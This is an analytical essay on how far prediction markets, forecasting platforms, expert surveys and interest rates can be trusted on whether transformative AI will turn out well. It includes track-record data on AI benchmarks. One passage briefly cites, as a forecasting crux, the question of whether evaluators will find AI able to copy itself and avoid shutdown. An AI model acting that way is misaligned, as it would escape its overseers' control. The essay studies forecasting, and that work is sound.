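According to the description of the moderators' market on Manifold, both 2050 and 2150 are "too late for profit-seeking bets". One user asked what the point of betting YES was, and another answered "belief the perceived probability will increase in the future". If a trader buys Singularia at 38% and sells at 45% a year later, she makes 18% without waiting for the market to settle.

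*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet closer to the events, assuming they will know more by then. Such bets can bring information into the price. If strong evidence about AI's behavior appears in 2035, someone who anticipated it and bought in 2030 could profit by selling to better-informed traders.

But she would make the same profit by anticipating a popular film that frightened people for no good reason. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that Manifold's markets on AI extinction "trade more like opinion polls". That may be true only some of the time, since the price is more informative when traders expect evidence soon than when they expect only changes in mood.

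### Winnings are useless to the dead

Even if traders were perfectly patient, the possibility of extinction would distort their bets. Suppose a trader gives a good outcome a 50% chance, a bad outcome that people survive 30%, and extinction 20%. If everyone dies, she loses nothing by having bet badly, because she would have had no use for the money anyway. Only the 80% of futures with survivors matter to her bet, and 50 of those 80 points are good:

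0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30) = 62.5%

She should therefore pay up to Ṁ0.625 for a share in "good", although she believes the chance of a good outcome is only 50%. By the same reasoning, a share in "bad but alive" is worth Ṁ0.375 to her and a share in "extinct" is worth nothing.

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a general formula for an event E when X is extinction before settlement:

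fair price = P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

A good outcome rules out extinction, so here the formula gives 0.50 × 1/0.80, or 62.5% again. Timing matters, because a bettor who expects extinction only after the market settles will still bear her losses. The effect is also small over short periods. In the essay's estimate, a 3% chance of AI extinction in 2025 would have raised the fair price of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that year from 9 cents to only 9.27 cents, assuming an invasion would slow AI down.

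The 62.5% assumes that she wouldn't have spent the money before the end. If she gives up a holiday to make the bet, she loses that holiday in every future, including the ones in which everyone later dies. Let f be the share of the money's value that she would otherwise have enjoyed before extinction. Her highest price is then

0.50 / (0.80 + 0.20 × f)

This equals 62.5% if f is 0 and 50% if f is 1. The survival bias in this example therefore ranges from zero to 12.5 points, before any discounting for delay.

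Survival bias could account for part of the gap between the two platforms on the five worlds. Metaculus forecasters gave Paperclipalypse 16.5% and the good worlds 47%. If traders held the same beliefs but ignored futures in which humanity goes extinct, they would price the good worlds at 47/83.5, or 56%. The price in the moderators' market was 74%, so survival bias could explain about 9 of the 27 points. Not all traders reason this way, because they priced Paperclipalypse at 7% in that market and 30% in tailcalled's.

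Scores have the same weakness. A Metaculus user who cares only about her score would enter 62.5% for "good", since nobody will score her if humanity goes extinct. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone writing on Metaculus's behalf said that the site encourages people to enter their true beliefs on such questions, which amounts to asking them to ignore the incentive.

### Cancelling the bets, and other ways around extinction

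Some market creators make their questions conditional on survival. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* comes with a promise to return everyone's stakes if humanity dies. In such a market, the correct price for a good outcome would be 62.5%, the chance of a good outcome if humanity survives. Multiplying this by the 80% chance of survival gives the overall 50%, but the 80% has to come from outside the market.

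In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that traders buy and sell tickets to a refuge, which would stay valuable until just before a catastrophe. The refuge might be in a mine, with years of food and 80 residents, and a ticket would admit its holder on certain dates. Each refuge would have a matching holiday resort with its own tickets. Both kinds of ticket could be made valid only if, say, the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. The price of a resort ticket would then reflect the chance of a break, while the price of a refuge ticket would also reflect the chance of a disaster afterward.

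One reader objected that the people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Ticket prices can also reflect only the dangers that a refuge helps people survive. If traders thought a hostile AI far beyond human ability would find the mine, they would pay nothing extra for a place in it, however likely they thought such an AI was. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* also points out that anyone who bets on catastrophe in such a market makes money only if the catastrophe happens.

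Another approach would let pessimists win even if humanity survives. In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century...*, a panel of experts in 2100 is supposed to estimate how likely survival was in 2024. If the panel decides that humanity was lucky to survive, with only a 60% chance, people who gave low estimates could win. But the panel would need to know how close humanity had come to disaster, and its members would all belong to a civilization that survived. Only three people had traded in the market.

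### Who decides whether it was good?

The creator of the Manifold market about 2035 alone decides how it resolves. In response to questions, the creator said that any superintelligence would count as "benign" if humanity survived, even if it was malign and had killed many people. If people are alive and politicians haven't significantly restrained AI, the creator will choose "AI winter", even if superintelligence still looks possible. In a copy with 28 traders, the "benign" answer had 27% and "AI winter" had 33%, and a reader who relied on the answers' names would badly misunderstand both figures.

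A single judge can at least explain such choices before people bet, but may have unusual standards and is unlikely to be available in 2150. The judge tailcalled, for instance, may settle by the market's own price.

Manifold's moderators can hand the job to successors, so the moderators' market doesn't depend on one person's lifespan. But today's traders don't know who the moderators of 2150 will be or what they will value. A degree of AI control that most people today would find appalling might seem normal to them.

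Metaculus' resolution councils offer a compromise, since the site can name the members and publish their criteria in advance. Using several judges also reduces careless mistakes. If each of three judges would misapply the criteria 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help when they all apply the same controversial idea of a good life. A council for 2150 would also need a way to replace its members.

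Doubt about the judge can change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a good outcome a 50% chance, and thinks the judge would call 90% of good futures good but also 40% of bad ones. She should forecast a 65% chance of a "good" ruling (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%).

### Predicting another group's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to pay forecasters for answering questions that will never be settled. They would divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to aim for the truth, the natural strategy is to aim for it too.

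In June 2021, they tested the idea on ten questions that would settle within four weeks, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and also recruited 17 superforecasters. The last column shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, so a more negative number means greater accuracy.

| Group | People | How to win a $100 prize | Median error |
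|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Come close to the actual results | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Come close to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |

The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also covered how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group with ordinary scoring did slightly better. The superforecasters beat all three groups on the first measure, with a score of −0.87.

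This is good evidence that people will make an effort to match a respected panel. It is weaker evidence for a question like 4118, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict the actual results, which gave them a reason to be right. Two teams forecasting whether AI will turn out well by 2150 can only try to match each other's forecasts.

Karger and colleagues give an example of this danger. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. Whichever number they all give, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modeling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer,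 they have to do it too to win.

That second condition is hard to meet for AI. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after four months of argument in the 2022 tournament. If someone paid an AI expert to match the superforecasters, her best answer would be their median of 0.38%, whatever she believed. Using only people with excellent records makes deliberate bias less likely but wouldn't remove an honest disagreement like this one.

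Forecasters may also leave out information that they don't expect the other team to find. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Other safeguards include anonymous teams, which make cheating harder, and prizes for good reasoning.

### Using the last forecaster in place of the truth

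Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market pays most forecasters according to the final forecast. They designed it so that later forecasters can correct anyone who tries to mislead the last forecaster, and they calculate how much independent evidence that correction requires.

The upper limit on one person's influence over the final forecast shrinks in proportion to c^k. Here k is the number of later forecasters with independent evidence, and c measures how similar the evidence looks whether the answer is yes or no. If each forecaster has a clue that points the right way 80% of the time, then

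c = 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.80

About three more forecasters halve the limit. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, c is 0.98 and halving the limit takes about 34 more forecasters. Clues about AI in 2150 are probably weak and widely shared, so even a long series of forecasters may provide little independent evidence.

Forecasters can also be rewarded for sharing a mistake. Suppose the forecast is 50% and a persuasive but wrong essay convinces one forecaster to enter 20%. If the final forecaster has read it too and also enters 20%, the first one's change counts as an improvement under the scoring formula and earns her 0.193, the same amount she would receive if the essay were right.

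Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that patterns other than honesty can be stable in their market. If everyone reversed the meaning of yes and no, entering 30% when they believed 70%, nobody could gain by being the only honest one. They consider this less plausible than honesty. Tests of similar methods have had mixed results, depending on design details.

So both methods can reward agreement instead of truth. They work best when people have a strong reason to expect honesty from one another and have different evidence. Publishing people's reasons might make it easier to spot agreement that isn't based on evidence. *Evidence Markets* (2026) treats the lack of reasons as a separate weakness of ordinary markets, because a price shows what traders believe but not why.

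### Questions that settle sooner

A platform can avoid the wait by asking about something that will happen in the next few years and would change people's view of the long run. Suppose a forecaster gives a good outcome a 50% chance overall. She thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will agree on inspections of AI companies by 2030, and that a good outcome has a 60% chance if they do. For her views to be consistent, she must give it about a 43% chance if they don't:

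0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 43.3% = 50%

In 2030, a platform can score her 40% forecast, but it still can't score the 60% or the 43%, which connect inspections to the outcome people care about. A forecaster could therefore be very good at predicting treaties and still be wrong about whether they help.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call good stand-ins for long-run outcomes "elusive". They suggest scoring people on how well they predict which short-term questions other forecasters will find most informative. This uses reciprocal scoring to judge the link between short-term questions and long-run outcomes, so it also risks rewarding a shared mistake. They accept that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but think even those would be worth having when so many lives are at stake.

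### Does anyone bet real money on a good outcome?

No real-money market seems to price a good outcome from transformative AI. Polymarket and Kalshi have had markets on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by a certain date, but those don't cover whether AGI turns out well. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* reported in 2025 that neither site had a market on human extinction, probably because buyers of NO could never lose.

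One private bet avoids that problem by paying the pessimist first. In a post on Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan describes giving Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky will repay with $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. Yudkowsky can enjoy the money even if he is right. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan. It hardly differs, and Yudkowsky would get better terms from a bank if he could borrow there at a real rate below 5.5%.

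If enough people expected the world to end, they would have little reason to save, and their borrowing would drive up interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting a very good outcome would have the same effect. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more.

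A standard textbook formula for the real interest rate shows both effects:

r = ρ + x + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, x is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and people expect 2% growth with no risk of extinction, r is 3%. r rises to 9% if people expect 8% growth instead, or if they still expect 2% growth but also a 6% chance of extinction each year.

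Interest rates could therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect it to be good. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

However, a low rate doesn't rule out a substantial minority view. If AI arrived in ten years and raised the rate from 3% to 9% for the next 20, the 30-year average would be 7%. Investors who gave this a 20% chance would want only about 3.8%, and ordinary changes in inflation policy or government borrowing could hide a rise that small.

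Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms, so its effect on rates is unclear. For example, someone who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment for aging might save more to afford it. People who fear extinction may not spend heavily either, since they would still have the debts if they were wrong.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models a different reason to save. If people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control, they will compete to be rich by then. In his main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though the extra saving might be expected to lower them. If he is right, low rates are even harder to reconcile with investors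 expecting transformative AI soon.

The remaining dispute is whether investors have thought about the question at all. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, one person argued that saying they haven't is the same as rejecting the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect available information. Under that theory, anyone who noticed that markets were ignoring AI could profit by borrowing at today's low rates, and enough people doing so would correct the price. But a borrower who is right about extinction can profit only by spending the money before it happens, and most people can't take out 30-year loans large enough to move the rate that governments pay.

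## What does past accuracy say about the weight these forecasts deserve?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of whether transformative AI will turn out well, so the best evidence of the forecasters' accuracy is how they did on AI questions that now have answers.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus analyzed all the AI questions it had settled. These were 64 yes-or-no questions, with forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions about a number or a date, with forecasts from 1,114 users.

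| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50%, or an even spread over the range | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, which favored people with good records | 0.182 | 0.103 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) splits a forecast of a number into many yes-or-no forecasts, such as "at most 10" and "at most 11", and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 17% lower than the know-nothing forecast (first row) on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on numbers and dates.

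Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time, can't always do much better than a 17% improvement. On a question with probability p, her expected Brier score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.25 at 50%. The crowd's 0.207 is about what she would get if every question had a true probability of 29% or 71%.

Critics had called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance, partly because they scored 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied with a simulation showing that even a perfectly calibrated community prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time, through bad luck. This answers the critics, but 64 questions are too few to rule out either perfect calibration or fairly poor calibration.

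Across all subjects, the site's average Brier score at the time was 0.126. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, which is plausible but hard to check. As Astral Codex Ten points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive on questions as easy as whether the sun will rise, so scores are only useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Benchmarks improved faster than most people expected

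An average score also doesn't show whether a crowd expects too much progress or too little. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for such a bias in forecasts on 69 settled questions from a tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned. He found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers.

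The tournament offered prize money, yet its forecasts were worse than usual for Metaculus. Their average log score, where higher is better, was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all settled questions of this type on the site. If the logarithm is to base 2, a typical tournament forecast gave the right answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would, compared with 4.5 times for the site as a whole. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer. Prieto also found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. Once a few dozen people have answered, adding more may therefore do little to improve a forecast.

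An earlier study, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), found weak evidence of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting more progress than occurred. The direction of the error may depend on the period and which questions Metaculus asked.

Later contests mostly suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

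The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
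| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get odds of 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI. But all four depend heavily on the rapid improvement of language models after 2022. If we count them as one observation of average strength, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

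The tournament's results on climate technology are another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected more carbon dioxide to be removed from the air than superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. So experts may have done better on AI partly because they generally expect technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts on climate technology worse.

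### The latest results

The institute's LEAP panel began only in 2025, but AI has already exceeded several of its forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

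This apparent five-year error is an underestimate of about three problems in a very small set. According to a comment below the post, there were 15 problems, and each of the four leading models had solved one when the panel was asked. Together they had solved three different ones. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

Within weeks, AI also came close to the panel's year-end forecast for software tasks. In April and May 2026, panelists estimated how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, reported a result of 3.1 hours, according to LEAP. That was slightly below both medians, with more than seven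 months of the year left.

Todd (2026) gives results up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He is on the panel, and had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast lower scores, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached a rate of $100 billion by July. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 did worse. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the proof. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or GDP.

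Early results like these exaggerate how often forecasters are too cautious. A forecast for December can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, even in April, but it can't be shown to be too high until December. The mathematics gold medal has the same problem, since that question would still be open if no AI had performed so well. The other benchmark results from Metaculus and the 2022 tournament make it unlikely that this bias explains the whole pattern of excess caution, but the size of that pattern is uncertain.

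Some people have expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their preliminary estimate in July 2026 was 75%.

None of these results shows whether to raise or lower a forecast of a good outcome. A forecaster who learns that AI is improving faster than she thought might become more hopeful, because cures and wealth could arrive sooner, or less hopeful, because there is less time to make AI safe.

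### Does accuracy carry over to distant questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of disaster by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Even a perfect test of this kind could only have shown what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right. So the result doesn't establish that short-range skill has little to do with being right about 2100, though that is one reading of it. The test was also weak, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and 38 questions are too few to reliably separate skill from luck.

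Individual participants in the tournament, including superforecasters, were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to raise an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend. Forecasters can extend a trend to predict next year's benchmark score, but they have no series of past transitions to superhuman AI from which to predict how one would turn out.

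Accuracy might also fall as forecasts reach further ahead. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts looking about two years ahead were worse than those looking less than a year ahead. But people make forecasts about transformative AI for dates as far off as 2100 or 2300, well beyond that range.

Few studies examine longer forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for the track records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and reported that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting rule to compare them with.

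*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, provides a better test. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probabilities of political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over longer ranges for border changes, where specialists had no short-range advantage. Expertise can therefore improve some forecasts as far as 25 years ahead.

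Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. In most years, most countries don't build a nuclear weapon or redraw their borders, so someone who expects little change will usually be right. Transformative AI, by definition, would change the world a great deal. A 25-year forecast made now would also reach only 2051, just past the deadline of the Metaculus question on the five worlds. No study has tested anyone's forecasts over a period as long as the 74 years from now to 2100.

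It is also unclear whether to prefer the judgment of domain experts or skilled generalists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies comparing the two, and many of those had serious flaws. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

### Why 2030 may settle little

Perhaps events in the next few years can show who is right, without anyone having to wait until 2100. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were worried about AI and 11 were not. The unworried group included nine superforecasters, and the worried group consisted of experts whom the funder's staff and members of the effective altruism community had suggested.

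In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median time spent was 80 hours for unworried participants and 31 for worried ones. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

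| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Unworried | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's median fell by five points, but argument may have contributed little to the drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between the groups, because each could summarize the other's arguments well.

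The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents expected the answer to close only 1.2 of the 22.7 points between them.

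A simplified example shows why it is hard to do better.

| | Worried | Unworried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI shows the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 60% | 20% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 15% | 0.5% | 14.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe as seen today | 24% | 1% | 23 points |

Using 40%, the average of their two forecasts in the first row, the expected gap in 2030 is

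0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 14.5 = 19.5 points

The test would narrow the gap by 3.5 points on average. But if AI showed the dangerous abilities, both people would be more worried but further apart than they are now.

The gap is expected to narrow only because the two disagree about what the test will find. If both gave the dangerous abilities a 40% chance and kept the same forecasts in the next two rows, they would be 19.5 points apart today and would expect the same gap afterward. So a crux helps close the gap only if people disagree about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction, so what happens by 2030 could do little to show which group was right.

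Combining cruxes would narrow the gap, though perhaps not by enough. If ten questions as good as the METR one each removed the same share of the remaining gap, about 13 of the 22.7 points would be left. In practice the questions would overlap, because a world in which AI can copy itself is probably also one in which it can do other alarming things.

These are averages, and a particular result could matter much more to one person. For at least half the participants in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told the final answer. In their example, someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

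The worried and unworried groups seem to disagree more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it ever will. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the unworried group's was 2450. For a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group's median probability was 40% and the unworried group's was 30%. That set was broader than existential catastrophe and included a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, so part of the agreement comes from how broadly bad outcomes were defined.

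More questions from the 2022 tournament will also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

Even if one side proves clearly more accurate about how capable AI will be in 2030, it could still be wrong about whether capable AI will harm people. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute says it remains an open question how much such a result should affect trust in forecasts for 2100.

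People who commented on the summary disagreed about how to interpret the stalemate. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support the prediction. Another agreed that this probably explains why worried people use theory, but said it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true. This commenter added that a long theoretical argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. That objection would be stronger if superforecasters had a better record on AI progress.

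### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability and conclude that none works for extinction by AI.

The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of drivers, but there are no known earlier civilizations that built superhuman AI. Forecasters can compare AI with new technologies or with the arrival of a more intelligent species, but those comparisons give very different answers. The worried and unworried groups in the adversarial collaboration started from roughly these two comparisons.

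The second is to calculate the probability from a tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid whose orbit they know. There is no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

That leaves personal judgment, which could deserve trust if forecasters had shown skill at this kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure that skill for rare and unprecedented disasters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 5%. Her expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse than that of a forecaster who says 1%. It would take about 100 independent questions of this kind for the difference between their scores to be twice its typical random variation.

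This last argument applies less to the forecast of a good outcome, though the other two apply fully. A forecast near 50% isn't about a rare event, and platforms can measure how well people do on questions with similar probabilities, but not whether that skill carries over to a single event of a new kind with no agreed definition of success.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities like these in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something without resting on a count of past cases. A person who knows nothing about a coin and a person who has tossed it a thousand times can both be right to give heads a 50% chance. People who refuse to use numbers still make a judgment, but they express it in words like "unlikely", which are harder to compare and impossible to score. Across hundreds of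 elections, wars and other one-off events, some forecasters' probabilities have roughly matched how often the events happened.

Alexander makes a strong case for stating a belief as a number. He doesn't show that a particular number is accurate, and the good records he relies on come mainly from questions that settled within a few years. A sincere belief is enough for a private forecaster to say 20%, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs reasons that people who disagree could accept before it restricts what they do.

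They recommend policies that would help whatever the risk is, including if it is negligible. Such policies avoid the dispute, but some decisions don't allow this. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth and would do as much harm as a million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it is worth adopting if

risk × 0.1 × 8 billion > 1 million

which means a risk above 0.125%. A government that rejects the measure on these grounds is acting as if the risk were lower, whether or not it names a number. The unworried group's final median of 0.12% is just below that line, and the worried group's 20% is 160 times above it.

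The probability matters most for measures with serious drawbacks. One unworried participant wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is true of any measure whose drawbacks are small enough to make it worthwhile at 1%, but not of one that is worthwhile only at 10% or more.

### What the evidence supports for each use

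Metaculus's track record provides almost no support for treating the 50% on question 4118 as a point estimate. A 50% forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.25 whether AI turns out well or badly, the same as a forecast by someone who knows nothing. The figure can still be useful to a reader who is nearly certain of either outcome without special evidence, since several hundred people have considered the question without reaching the same certainty. Nothing in the record justifies treating 47% and 53% as different answers. There is even less reason to read a 1% forecast precisely, because too few AI questions have been settled to show that the crowd's 1% forecasts come true one time in a hundred.

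The numbers are much better evidence of disagreement, because this use requires only that people report their views honestly. After eight weeks of discussion, one group in the adversarial collaboration still considered a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the other group did. The two figures show that informed people have not settled the matter and that more discussion of the same kind is unlikely to settle it soon. They don't show how common each view is, because the institute recruited participants for their opposing views.

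A change in a forecast can be a useful signal when the same people answer both times and give their reasons. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact for LEAP in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose, but the average hides differences between respondents. On the ten-level scale, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

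The benchmark results also suggest that crowds react late. If forecasters used all the available evidence, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. But for several years, anyone who guessed that the next benchmark score would exceed the typical forecast would usually have been right. A rise in the forecast pace of AI may therefore reflect evidence that was available earlier. No equivalent evidence exists for forecasts of a good outcome, because none of them has resolved.

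Comparing policies could be the most valuable use of these forecasts, but it has the least evidence behind it. If a forecaster is 20 points too pessimistic about the future both with and without a treaty, the errors cancel and her estimate of the treaty's effect is still right. But simply comparing a forecast that assumes the treaty with one that assumes no treaty can give the wrong estimate of its effect, even when both probabilities are correct.

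Suppose there is a 50% chance of a frightening AI accident by 2030, and that governments have a 70% chance of agreeing on inspections if one happens and a 10% chance otherwise. Suppose also that inspections always raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points.

| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome after an accident | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of a good outcome without an accident | 60% | 70% |
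| Overall forecast | 55% | 52.5% |

The overall forecast is lower with inspections (52.5%) than without them (55%), because governments mostly agree to inspections when the outlook is already bad. An official who compared the two numbers would reject a policy that helps in every case. Question writers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to assume that governments decide by lottery. But only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can score the predicted difference between them.

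Forecasters may agree about priorities even when their probabilities differ widely. In surveys for the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to spend on reducing existential risks. When the task was instead to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in their final answers.
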